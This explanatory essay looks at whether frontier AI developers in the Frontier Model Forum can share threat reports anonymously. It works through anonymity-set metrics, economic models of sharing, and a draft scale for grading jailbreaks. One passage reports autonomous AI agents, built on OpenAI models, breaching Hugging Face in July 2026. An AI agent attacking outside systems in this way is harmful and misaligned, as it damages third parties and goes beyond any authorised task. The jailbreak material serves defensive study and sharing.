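# Anonymity in threat sharing among a small number of frontier AI developers

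## What do frontier AI developers share about threats, and under what rules?

Threat sharing is the practice of telling other organisations about attacks, attackers and weaknesses so that they can defend themselves. Banks and power companies have done it for years, often through their sector's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have had their own arrangement since March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit they fund. The Forum has six members, whereas an ISAC can have hundreds, and in a group that small a warning that leaves out the victim's name may still reveal who the victim is.

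In a hypothetical case, one of the six developers finds an intruder on its network, close to the servers that hold its model weights. Anyone who copies these weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model. The security team has a few indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack: an internet address that the intruder's software contacted, the fingerprint of a malicious file, and a domain name. It also knows that the intruder got in through a flaw in a tool that the other developers probably use. With this information, the other five could search their own systems the same day. But they compete with the company for customers and staff, and a warning would reveal that its defences had failed. The company could leave its name off, but each recipient could rule itself out, leaving only five possible victims.

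Threat sharing depends on candour, which means willingness to report early, in usable detail, and even when the facts are embarrassing. A company can take part in good standing with very little candour. It might wait until its investigation ends, send the file fingerprint but withhold how the intruder got in, or decide that an intruder who never reached the model weights is not worth mentioning.

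### Sharing, reporting and public disclosure

The company in this case could tell its peers, a government or everyone. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes between the first two. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, and participants pass findings in several directions, both before and after something goes wrong. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority that a qualifying event has happened, and a law, regulation or order usually requires it. The brief also covers incident response, the work of containing an attack and recovering from it. Although response is not itself a way of sharing information, it can involve outside lawyers, forensic consultants and sometimes government agencies, so a victim rarely keeps the news entirely to itself.

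Developers also disclose threats publicly, which the brief does not discuss separately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, listed examples in late 2025: a series of OpenAI reports going back to February 2024, two from Anthropic in 2025 and one from Google in January 2025. These mostly describe outsiders misusing the companies' models, and they show the publisher catching the abuse. A company that describes a break-in to its own network gets no such credit, and the attackers can also read what it publishes.

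The distinction matters for the invented case because an intrusion that came close to the weights, but perhaps took nothing, may not meet any legal threshold for reporting. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs belong in voluntary channels. Other developers can still act on these events, but nobody can compel a company to mention them. The Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It also warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. Whether it does depends on how governments draft their reporting laws.

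### The Forum and its agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a trade organisation for crafting new AI regulations and policies. Its founders also tasked it with setting up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information on AI safety and risks. The Forum later announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. It still had the same six members on 4 June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed them to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

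The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions help keep its membership small. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating their risks, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. Some frontier developers, including xAI, are not members. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with industry partners.

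Member companies also run the Frontier Model Forum and fund it through their fees. Its *Our mission* page describes an operating board of their representatives. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year and names one board member from each company, most of them policy executives. The people who oversee the channel therefore work for the companies that would send and receive the warnings.

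All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation, in which the members' experts and lawyers settled the scope and the legal protections. The Forum also tried out briefings on material that members had already published, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks that Anthropic had described, and alerted researchers at the other firms. Readers already knew which firm had published the material, so nobody had to decide whether to hide the source.

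Meserole calls the result a voluntary "side agreement". It covers information in three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that may compromise the safety, security or intended working of a frontier model. Examples are jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its developer's safety rules, and data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members may share details of potential attackers, their methods and indicators of compromise.
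- **Capabilities of concern:** things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement also restricts how recipients use the information. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access, planning for incidents, finding and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems, strengthening safeguards, evaluating models, developing them more safely, safety research, and writing internal safety policy. The list does not allow a sales team to use a rival's breach to win customers.

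A rule about how recipients may use shared information gives real but limited protection, because it doesn't control what they infer from it. Executives who have concluded that a rival lost control of part of its network will still know this when they next bid against that rival, and it would be very hard to show that the knowledge had influenced them.

Competition law also makes developers cautious, because it restricts what rivals may tell one another. The Forum says that its legal and technical set-up ensures compliance with antitrust law. Yet in June 2026 Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on which security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control rules, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to a government agency. Company lawyers who are unsure of the answers will tend to remove details from a warning before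 it is sent.

### Which reports have a victim?

The Forum puts all three categories under one agreement, but they differ a good deal in what they reveal about a company. A jailbreak is a technique, so a developer can describe the prompt, say what it unlocks and suggest a defence without describing an attack on anybody. The other developers can then try it on their own models.

The Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, released in 2026, is a good example of how much a report can convey in this way. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its aim as a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* likens it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and sets out how it works. Raters give a jailbreak four scores, each from zero to three:

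| Component | A score of zero | A score of three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools already offer | The model performs attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer it throughout | A novice can run it with little effort |
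| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, with capability gain setting both a minimum and a maximum for the rest. A jailbreak that only helps attackers flood a website with traffic would score zero on capability gain, because they can already buy that service. The baseline changes as models and tools improve, so the same technique could score differently two years later. The scale is a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

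All four scores describe the technique, so a developer could send them to its five rivals without saying whose model was jailbroken. The jailbreak has to be tested on a particular model, which a developer may have good reason not to name. Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale when it brought its model Claude Fable 5 back into service, after what Tom's Hardware describes as an incident that had made the model temporarily unavailable. Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how serious their findings are. A shared scale might shorten those disputes, and it works just as well without the model's name.

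An intrusion is different because it has a victim. Indicators such as internet addresses and file fingerprints carry no company name, and they reveal little about any one developer if the same attacker has probed all six. But they are often the least useful part of a warning. Defenders also want to know how the intruder got in, which systems it crossed, what it was looking for and how close it came to getting it. Those details describe one company's systems, so removing them protects the victim but gives the other developers less to act on.

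Reports on capabilities raise another problem, because they can expose a commercial secret rather than a failure. They usually concern something that the reporting company's newest model can do and earlier models could not. If that model is unreleased, a warning about it reveals to competitors how far the company has got. Competition lawyers are also likely to scrutinize rivals who share information about unreleased products.

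### Results so far, and what remains unpublished

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the information covered by the agreement, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols". Members had also used the agreement to develop material on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends, including guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. In May the Forum said the shared information had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across member firms.

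These are the Forum's own statements, and outsiders have no figures to check them against. Nearly all the examples are of information that doesn't have to come from a victim. The Forum does say that members exchanged information related to threats, but that could mean a profile of a hacking group as easily as an account of a break-in.

The Frontier Model Forum intends to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels with industry and governments where needed. Adding participants would increase the number of companies that an unnamed report could be about. It would also increase the number of competitors reading the report, some of whom the existing members may trust less.

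Outside the Forum, developers also deal with each other and with governments. According to Meserole, many have voluntary one-to-one channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) relayed a report that the two companies were negotiating the right to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities. They had not completed an agreement. Neither company would be anonymous in such an exchange, but both evidently thought it worth pursuing.

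In its main public accounts of the agreement, from the March 2025 announcement to Meserole's June 2026 testimony, the Forum does not include the agreement's text or say how many reports members have made. It also does not say whether any report concerned an intrusion into a member's systems, or whether it removes the sender's name before passing a report on. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute judged that details of the agreement's implementation and use were "unclear". The Forum has since described the permitted uses and given some examples.

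There are only hints about whether reports identify their senders. The Frontier Model Forum describes the exchange as secure and confidential, but confidentiality keeps outsiders from reading a report and does not hide the sender from the other five members. The Forum also writes that it brings together the teams at each company who work directly on technical solutions, which suggests that the participants are engineers who know one another's employers. That would suit an exchange of jailbreaks well enough. The Forum has not said whether a company with an intruder near its model weights would use the same channel or a more discreet one.

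## Why does an unnamed report still identify its victim in a small group?

A developer that leaves its name off a report wants source anonymity, meaning that recipients cannot tell which organisation the report came from or concerns. The developer is hidden among all the organisations that the report could be about, which researchers call the anonymity set. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, trace the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum, who used it in 1988 to judge networks in which people send messages without revealing who wrote them. The set can range from everyone in the network, which is the best case, to a single person, who then has no anonymity.

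The number of possible victims depends on who reads the report. Suppose the six members are A, B, C, D, E and F (the letters don't stand for particular companies), and B has an intruder near its model weights. B warns the others without giving its name. An outsider who gets hold of the warning has six candidates, while each of the other members can rule itself out and has five.

B can reveal its identity in two ways. *Towards measuring anonymity* (Díaz, Seys and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes connection anonymity, which hides where a message comes from as it travels, from data anonymity, which requires that nothing in the message identifies anyone. An encrypted drop box could give B connection anonymity, but the report would still identify B if it contained a sentence that only B could have written. In a group of six, there may be many such sentences.

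### Identification by elimination

In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) showed that postal code, birth date and sex can be enough to put a name back on a medical record. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had medical data on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. The agency believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge, which contained the same three fields, for twenty dollars. William Weld, then governor of the state, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three who lived in his postal code.

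Postal code, birth date and sex together form a quasi-identifier, a set of details that can single someone out once a reader matches them with another source. Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, requires every combination of quasi-identifying values in a table to appear in at least k rows. If k is two, each person shares those values with at least one other person in the table. The data holder can meet this requirement by making the details coarser, for instance by giving a year of birth instead of a date.

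An incident report is a single record, so there are no other rows for it to match, as k-anonymity would require. Sweeney's more general condition, k-map, fits better because it requires the released details to match at least k real entities, whether or not those entities appear in the release. K-map is harder to check because the sender has to know what readers can find out about all the other candidates. In a group of six, k can't exceed five for a reader who is also a member, because members can rule themselves out.

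An ordinary technical detail can easily reduce the number of possible victims. Suppose that, of six developers, only A and B rent their computing, while C, D, E and F own their data centres. B's unnamed report mentions that the intruder used a stolen key to a rented cloud account. C, D, E and F can now narrow the victim to A or B, as can any outsider who knows how the six get their computing. A can also rule itself out, so it knows that its competitor B was the victim.

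### When some candidates are likelier than others

Counting candidates treats them as equally likely, and readers seldom see them that way. A company with a famous model attracts more attacks, and one with a weak security team stops fewer of them. Serjantov and Danezis therefore proposed measuring the reader's uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory, and Díaz and colleagues independently arrived at a similar measure:

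H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the reader assigns to a candidate. H is the sum, over all candidates, of p times the base-2 logarithm of p, with the sign reversed. It is measured in bits, and is zero when the reader is certain and highest when all candidates are equally likely. Andersson and Lundin explain H in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics* as a lower bound on the average number of yes-or-no questions the reader would still need to ask to find the right candidate.

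Few people have a feel for bits, so Andersson and Lundin convert the result back into a number of candidates by calculating 2^H. This is the effective anonymity set: the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the reader just as uncertain. (Serjantov and Danezis use the similar term "effective size" for H itself.)

Suppose an outsider gives A a probability of 0.4, B 0.3, C and D 0.1 each, and E and F 0.05 each. H is then about 2.15 bits and the effective set about 4.4, so the unequal odds reduce the victim's cover by the equivalent of about one and a half companies. The table uses the same invented odds for the rest of the example.

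| Reader and what it knows | H (bits) | Effective set | Likeliest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, all six equally likely | 2.58 | 6 | Any, at 17% |
| Member A, the other five equally likely | 2.32 | 5 | Any of the five, at 20% |
| Outsider, unequal odds | 2.15 | 4.4 | A, at 40% |
| Member A, same odds but ruling itself out | 1.96 | 3.9 | B, at 50% |
| Outsider, same odds plus the rented account | 0.99 | 2.0 | A, at 57% |
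| Member A, same odds plus the rented account | 0 | 1 | B, at 100% |

In the fifth row, the outsider wrongly suspects A. That suspicion helps keep B anonymous but harms A, so A has a strong reason to deny the rumour, and its denial would expose B.

Average uncertainty can be high even when a reader can narrow down the likely victims. Díaz and colleagues divide H by its maximum to get a score between zero and one, and tentatively suggest that 0.8 is adequate. The outsider with unequal odds scores 0.83, even though it has a 70% chance of being right if it guesses that the victim is A or B. Two equally likely candidates get the maximum score of one. Andersson and Lundin also discuss a cruder measure, the highest probability that the reader assigns to any candidate. This is probably more useful to a company deciding whether to report, since a competitor can act on a strong suspicion without being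 certain. B can only guess at either measure, because both depend on what its readers believe.

### What else gives the victim away

Technical details, such as a rented account, are the most obvious clue. A report might reveal the hardware, software or services an organisation uses, which *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) lists among the risks of sharing. Such a detail could fit thousands of companies across a whole economy, but among six developers that recruit from one another, engineers may well know who trains on which chips and who uses which scheduling tool.

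Some clues are accidental and easy to remove. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) notes that several standard formats for exchanging threat data leak names and email addresses, sometimes including the contact details of the person responsible for the incident report. Software can delete those fields, but disguising a writing style takes more effort. A security team has its own template, spelling and perhaps names for hacking groups, and readers who have seen a dozen of its reports will recognise them. B could have the text rewritten by someone else who understands it well enough not to introduce errors.

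Events outside the report can also identify the victim. If B makes all its staff reset their passwords on Monday and an unnamed warning reaches the other members on Tuesday, they will connect the two. B can delay the warning by a few weeks, but the other members then go without it for that time. Staff also talk about incidents. In interviews for *A Structured Analysis of Information Security Incidents in the Maritime Sector* (2021), two interviewees knew of incidents at other companies that had never become public. One interviewee proposed making all reports anonymous to prevent damage to a company's image, but that would work poorly if readers had already heard about the incident.

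One member may also run another's systems. If C sells B the cloud service that the intruder broke into, C may have the relevant logs, and B may have called C's support line before writing the report. C may therefore already know that B is the victim, whatever B leaves out of the report.

A company that reports more than once is easier to identify. Suppose its first report could have come only from A or B, and its second only from B or D. A reader who knows that both came from the same sender can tell that it was B. Sweeney describes the same weakness in tables, where two releases can each satisfy k-anonymity and still identify people when someone links them. The obvious defence is to hide which reports share a source, but the other developers then have to judge each alarming message on its own. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, describes an arrangement that instead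 links contributions from the same unnamed source on purpose, so that the source can build a reputation and recipients learn to trust it.

Members can also work out who the victim is by sharing what they know. Díaz and colleagues exclude from the anonymity set any participant that the observer controls, and they show that when all participants but one collaborate, the last has no anonymity. The members of a small group can do this in an ordinary conversation. If A, C, D and E each say that the report wasn't theirs, only B and F remain. F will probably say the same, since it has no reason not to. B would then have to lie to avoid being identified, because staying silent would also give it away.

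Finally, later news can identify the source of an anonymous report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount a case from July 2026. On the 16th, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach that it attributed to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models were responsible. If OpenAI had anonymously told other developers between those dates that its agents had attacked an outside company, it would have lost its anonymity by the 21st at the latest.

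B can't account for all of this when it writes the report. Sweeney's method assumes that a data holder can identify which details readers could match with outside information, but she concedes that the holder can't always know what each recipient knows. She suggests that contracts and policies have to cover some of the remaining risk.

### What the other developers lose

B could cut every detail that might point to it, but the other developers need most of them:

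| Detail in B's report | What it tells a competitor | What the others lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder used a key to a rented cloud account | The victim is A or B | They don't know which kind of key to replace |
| The name of the tool with the flaw | The victim uses that tool | They can't patch it or switch it off |
| The date of the first break-in | They can match it with an outage or a password reset | They must search months of logs instead of days |
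| The route from the account to the weights | How the victim's network is laid out | They can't check whether the same route is open on their own systems |

B could make the details less specific, writing "credentials" instead of "a key to a rented cloud account" and "spring" instead of a date. The statement would then apply to more companies, which widens the anonymity set but also makes the report less useful. Sweeney warns that withholding details can leave data "practically useless". Adding random noise, a common technique for protecting statistics, would be worse here because a slightly wrong internet address helps no one.

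Some evidence suggests that organisations can share less and still benefit. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) tested how well organisations could predict attacks after pooling their records. When partners shared only what they knew about attackers that both had already seen, their predictions improved almost as much as when they shared everything. This approach works for attackers who go through long lists of targets, and some of the traffic that reaches frontier developers surely comes from them. But the other five may never have seen the intruder in B's warning, and an exchange limited to familiar attackers would leave out the one they most need to hear about.

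### Would more members help?

If six candidates are too few to hide the victim, a larger group is the right remedy for many reports. *Using trust and anonymity to expand the use of anonymizing systems* (Vance, Lowry and Wilson) finds that systems that hide participants' identities and separate data from its originators are promising for security information, partly because they cost relatively little and benefit from wider participation. If all 120 members of a group use the same email software and one of them reports an attack on it, another member who reads the report has 119 candidates for the victim.

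A membership list can overstate how many members are likely to have sent an unnamed report, because some members never share. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022) examined a sharing community run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. In February 2022 the community had 1,908 member organisations, and about three-quarters of them (1,423) had shared nothing with the community as a whole. Some may have shared privately in smaller circles, which the researchers couldn't observe. But a reader wondering who had sent an unnamed report to the whole community would look first among the other 485.

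The content of a report can shrink the set much further. Suppose that the group of 120 consists of the six developers and 114 banks, hospitals and software firms, and that an unnamed report describes an attempt to steal the weights of a leading model. A hospital has no such weights. A reader who is sure that the victim is a frontier developer has six candidates, or five if the reader is one of the six. If a more cautious reader allows a 5% chance that the victim is one of the 114 and divides the rest equally among the six, the effective anonymity set is still only about 8.5. B has gained almost no anonymity from the larger group, and 114 more organisations have its report.

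Only other companies with weights worth stealing would make the victim much harder to identify, and there are few of them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes a field in which a small number of private labs control the critical capabilities. The experts consulted for it ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all the priorities for AI security, so such reports are clearly in demand. If the Frontier Model Forum's planned expansion brought in four more frontier developers, a member reading a report about stolen weights would have nine candidates instead of five, before considering any of the clues. That would improve anonymity, but the member could still check each candidate individually.

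A larger group would therefore help most with reports about widely used software and ordinary criminals, which do the sender little harm even if it is identified, and least with reports of an intrusion near the model weights.

### Rivals, the public and the attacker

Díaz and colleagues insist that a measure of anonymity holds only for the observer it assumes, and B has three to think about.

The victim's rivals can identify it most easily. They receive every report, rule themselves out, and know from their own work what the technical details imply. The public sees a report only if someone leaks it, starts with all six developers as candidates, and usually knows less about what each one rents. But a journalist with a leaked copy could soon learn as much as the rivals by calling a few former employees.

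The attacker already knows whom it attacked, so leaving out B's name hides nothing from it. But it may not know that B has noticed. If it finds out, it can change its tools, delete its traces or hurry to copy the weights before B shuts it out. The attacker might see the report through a leak, or because it has also broken into a company that received it. The second possibility calls for caution in a group whose members all attract the same spies, and the risk grows with each recipient. *Beyond Free Riding* adds that an adversary who obtains shared information can try to use it against other targets that have been slow to patch.

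An attacker who has broken into several developers may not know which of them detected it, but the indicators of compromise in a report can give this away. If the attacker used a different internet address for each victim, it can tell from an address in the report which operation failed. Rivals who have never seen that address learn almost nothing from it about who the victim is. Naming B would tell the rivals who was attacked, but would tell the attacker nothing new. B can leave out its name without making the warning less useful. If it also leaves out the address, the attacker learns less, but the other five developers have nothing to search for.

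## What does a developer lose when others learn that it was attacked?

B's losses depend on who connects B with the report. A rival can use the knowledge to win a customer or hire an engineer, a customer can leave, a regulator can open an inquiry, and another attacker can try the same way in. A warning that stays among the six members therefore harms B much less than the same warning published in a newspaper.

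### What each audience can do

A developer's rivals would be the first to learn that it was attacked. Suppose A learns of an attack on B while both are bidding to supply models to a bank. Under the Forum's rules, A's sales staff could not mention the intrusion, but they could suggest that the bank ask every bidder about recent break-ins. A's recruiters could make a similar suggestion to a researcher who worries about someone stealing a copy of her work. A may also learn from the report how B arranges its computing and where B's defences are weak.

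A rival can also pass the news on. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, point out that someone who obtains a company's report from a sharing group can damage the company by anonymously making the breach public. With five recipients, the attacked developer might never learn which of them did it. They also describe a dispute from January 2003, in which Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, had passed the firm's findings to outsiders, including potential competitors. The firm cut its ties with CERT.

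Customers usually learn later, but they can do more damage. Hackers broke into the online retailer Egghead.com in 2000, and according to Gal-Or and Ghose, customer backlash contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. They also cite a 2002 report in which IT executives worried more about consumer confidence after a breach than about direct financial damage. A developer's business customers send it confidential documents, so they have reason to care about its security. An intruder looking for model weights may never have touched those documents, but B would have to persuade its customers of that.

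A developer sometimes has to tell regulators about an attack. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the safety and security part of the EU's AI Code of Practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the problem. Their reports must cover the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events and the root cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines based on the assumption that a company has already found the cause produce premature and unreliable reports. A company that later corrects its first report may look as if it hid something. Plaintiffs' lawyers will want the same records and may get them unless the law protects the records from disclosure.

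Other attackers learn that B's defences can fail, and perhaps how. In a second case from Gal-Or and Ghose, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and posted the details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. A leak like that would hurt B most while it was still making repairs. But Schechter and Smith (2003), cited by Gal-Or and Ghose, argued that sharing can also discourage attackers, presumably because a method that has worked on one company stops working on the others.

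### Share prices after a breach

Economists often measure what a breach costs investors with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then compare the actual return around the announcement with the return they would have expected:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. If α is zero and β is one, and the company's shares fall by 3% when the market falls by 1%, the abnormal return is −2%. Researchers add up each company's abnormal returns over a few days and average the totals across many companies.

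Campbell and colleagues found in 2003 that some breaches lead to statistically significant falls in a company's market value. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites this result without giving the size of the falls, which could be small. Because the result covers only some breaches, a company deciding whether to report also needs to know whether its own breach is of the kind that lowers market value. The study's data also predate every frontier developer's current business.

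Newer data would not solve the main difficulties in measuring this loss. A privately held developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has no daily share price. Its investors may hear of an intrusion months later, when they examine the company before a funding round, and any discount they demand will be hard to separate from their views on its revenue and latest model. The other four members of the Forum belong to large listed companies, where a loss can be too small to see in the share price. For a company worth $2 trillion, a loss of $50 million is 0.0025% of its value, far less than its share price moves on an ordinary day.

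Event studies measure how investors react to public news, so they leave out breaches that companies kept secret and can't show what happens when only five competitors find out.

### Silence without embarrassment

Even a company with no reputation to lose might keep its findings to itself. Gordon and colleagues show this with a model of two firms, each protecting one set of information. Each firm decides how much to spend on security, and a breach would cost it a fixed amount, L. Its own spending lowers its chance of a breach, and so does its partner's spending if the partner shares what it learns. Each firm tries to minimize its expected loss plus its security spending.

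One of their examples gives the chance of a breach as

P = 1 / ((x + 1)(y + 1))

where x is the firm's own spending and y is the part of its partner's spending that benefits it through sharing. Suppose, with invented amounts in millions of dollars, that a breach would cost 100. Without sharing, the firm does best to spend 9. It then has a 10% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of 19. If its partner shares knowledge worth 3, the firm can cut its own spending to 4, which gives it a 5% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of 9.

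Sharing doesn't always make a firm safer. In another of the paper's examples, the firm cuts its security spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. In both examples somebody forces the partner to share, and total costs always fall when that happens.

The result changes when each firm can decide how much to share and knows the other's decision before it sets its budget. If one firm shares more, its partner can spend less. The partner then has less knowledge to share in return, so the first firm's costs go up. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only stable outcome is for both firms to share nothing, although both would be better off if they shared everything.

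In this model, neither firm loses reputation or customers to the other. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out competition, and they note that a firm that profits from a rival's breach would have another reason to keep quiet. Anonymity would therefore not solve the free-riding problem, because even if B could hide its identity perfectly, it might still prefer to receive other companies' warnings without sending any.

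The remedy they analyse would work badly with anonymity. The sharing organisation would charge each member for the losses the others suffered, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the others would have expected under full sharing. Each member would then gain from protecting the rest. But the organisation would have to verify who had suffered a breach and what it had cost, which is the information a nervous member wants to hide.

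The model treats shared knowledge as a product of security spending. This fairly describes a tested defence against jailbreaks, but it fits B's warning less well, because B learned about its intruder by being attacked and would need little more than the time to write the warning. The evidence Gordon and colleagues offer for weak sharing is also thin and old. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

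### When the firms are competitors

Gal-Or and Ghose add the competition that Gordon and colleagues left out. In their model, two firms that sell similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Customers buy more from a firm that invests in security, and they trust it more when its competitor shares useful information with it. But a firm that shares may suffer "leakage costs", the sales it loses because news of its breaches gets out.

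Leakage costs depend on what both firms do. The paper's example is

leakage cost = α₁s₁² − α₂s₂² − α₃s₁s₂

where s₁ is how much the firm shares, from zero to one, s₂ is how much its rival shares, and α₁ is larger than α₂ and α₃ together. With invented values of 10, 3 and 2 for the three constants, a firm that shares half of its information while its rival shares nothing has a leakage cost of 2.5. If the rival also shares half, the cost drops to 1.25. Some customers who would have switched to the rival now stay, because they are as likely to hear about its breaches too.

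This has the surprising result that the firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. A firm that shares makes its rival's product more attractive, so the rival can raise its price, and the firm can then raise its own. The benefit is larger when the two would otherwise have undercut each other more. Larger firms also share more, since they gain more sales from any increase in customer confidence. Even so, the firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the level that would be best for society is higher still.

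Much of this depends on Gal-Or and Ghose's assumptions. They assume that whatever a firm shares is true, and that leakage costs outweigh the benefits at full sharing, which is why the firms never share everything. If sharing reduces demand for the other firm's product instead of increasing it, neither firm shares anything. If shared information lowers the cost of each additional sale, it can lead the rival to compete harder on price, which weakens the case for sharing. That might apply to AI developers, because the cost of checking what customers ask a model to do grows with the number of requests.

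It is unclear whether sharing threat information raises demand for frontier models. A serious theft of weights at one developer might drive customers away from all of them, which would give each developer a stake in the others' security. But a bank that learned only of an intrusion at developer B might move its business to developer A. Customers also can't see a confidential exchange, so a warning from B to A gives them little reason to trust A more.

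Both models have only two firms, so a firm that receives a report knows who sent it. Neither model can therefore show how much more the firms would share if they could share anonymously.

### How much anonymity would B need?

As a simple rule, B should send the warning if the benefit to B is greater than qL, where q is the chance that readers identify B and L is what B would then lose. The chance q depends partly on the number of candidates. The amounts here are invented because no developer has published such figures.

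Suppose the warning is worth $2 million to B and identification would cost it $50 million. Then q has to be below 2/50, or 4%. If every candidate is equally likely and a reader picks one, B needs more than 25 candidates.

| Equally likely candidates | q | Expected loss if L is $50 million | Highest L that a $2 million benefit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $25 million | $4 million |
| 5 | 20% | $10 million | $10 million |
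| 9 | 11% | $5.6 million | $18 million |
| 25 | 4% | $2 million | $50 million |
| 50 | 2% | $1 million | $100 million |

With five candidates, as there are among the Forum's current members, the expected loss is five times the benefit. Adding four members would still leave the loss much larger than the benefit.

The benefit to B of sending a warning may also be smaller than it looks, because a warning mainly protects its recipients. B gains if one of them recognises the intruder and can explain how it operates, or if the others later send warnings in return. Warnings that B would have received anyway don't count as a gain.

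On the other hand, B would probably lose less than $50 million if only its rivals identified it. Suppose that the rivals' knowledge would cost B $5 million and public exposure another $45 million. A 20% chance that the rivals identify B gives an expected loss of $1 million. A 2% chance that the warning leaks to the public and exposes B adds $0.9 million, and the total of $1.9 million is just below the benefit. If the chance of a leak is 5%, the total is $3.25 million and B stays silent. A group that keeps warnings confidential can therefore get this one even though its members may guess who sent it.

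The rule assumes that B cares only about averages. A young company that could not survive the worst outcome would demand a larger benefit than the rule suggests.

### The OpenAI intrusion of 2023

OpenAI faced a decision like B's early in 2023, before the Frontier Model Forum existed, after a hacker got into its internal messaging systems. The New York Times made the intrusion public in an article that relied on two people familiar with it, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) adds that the intrusion is not believed to have exposed training data, algorithms,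 results or customer data.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Two people said the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The executives also did not consider the hack a threat to national security, since they took the intruder for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government.

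These reasons concern customers, partners and the government, but not the other developers, who might have wanted to know how somebody got into a messaging system full of research discussions, whether or not the intruder worked for a government. The New York Times article mentions no warning to them. To give one, OpenAI would have had to approach its competitors one by one, without the confidentiality and limits on use that the members agreed to two years later.

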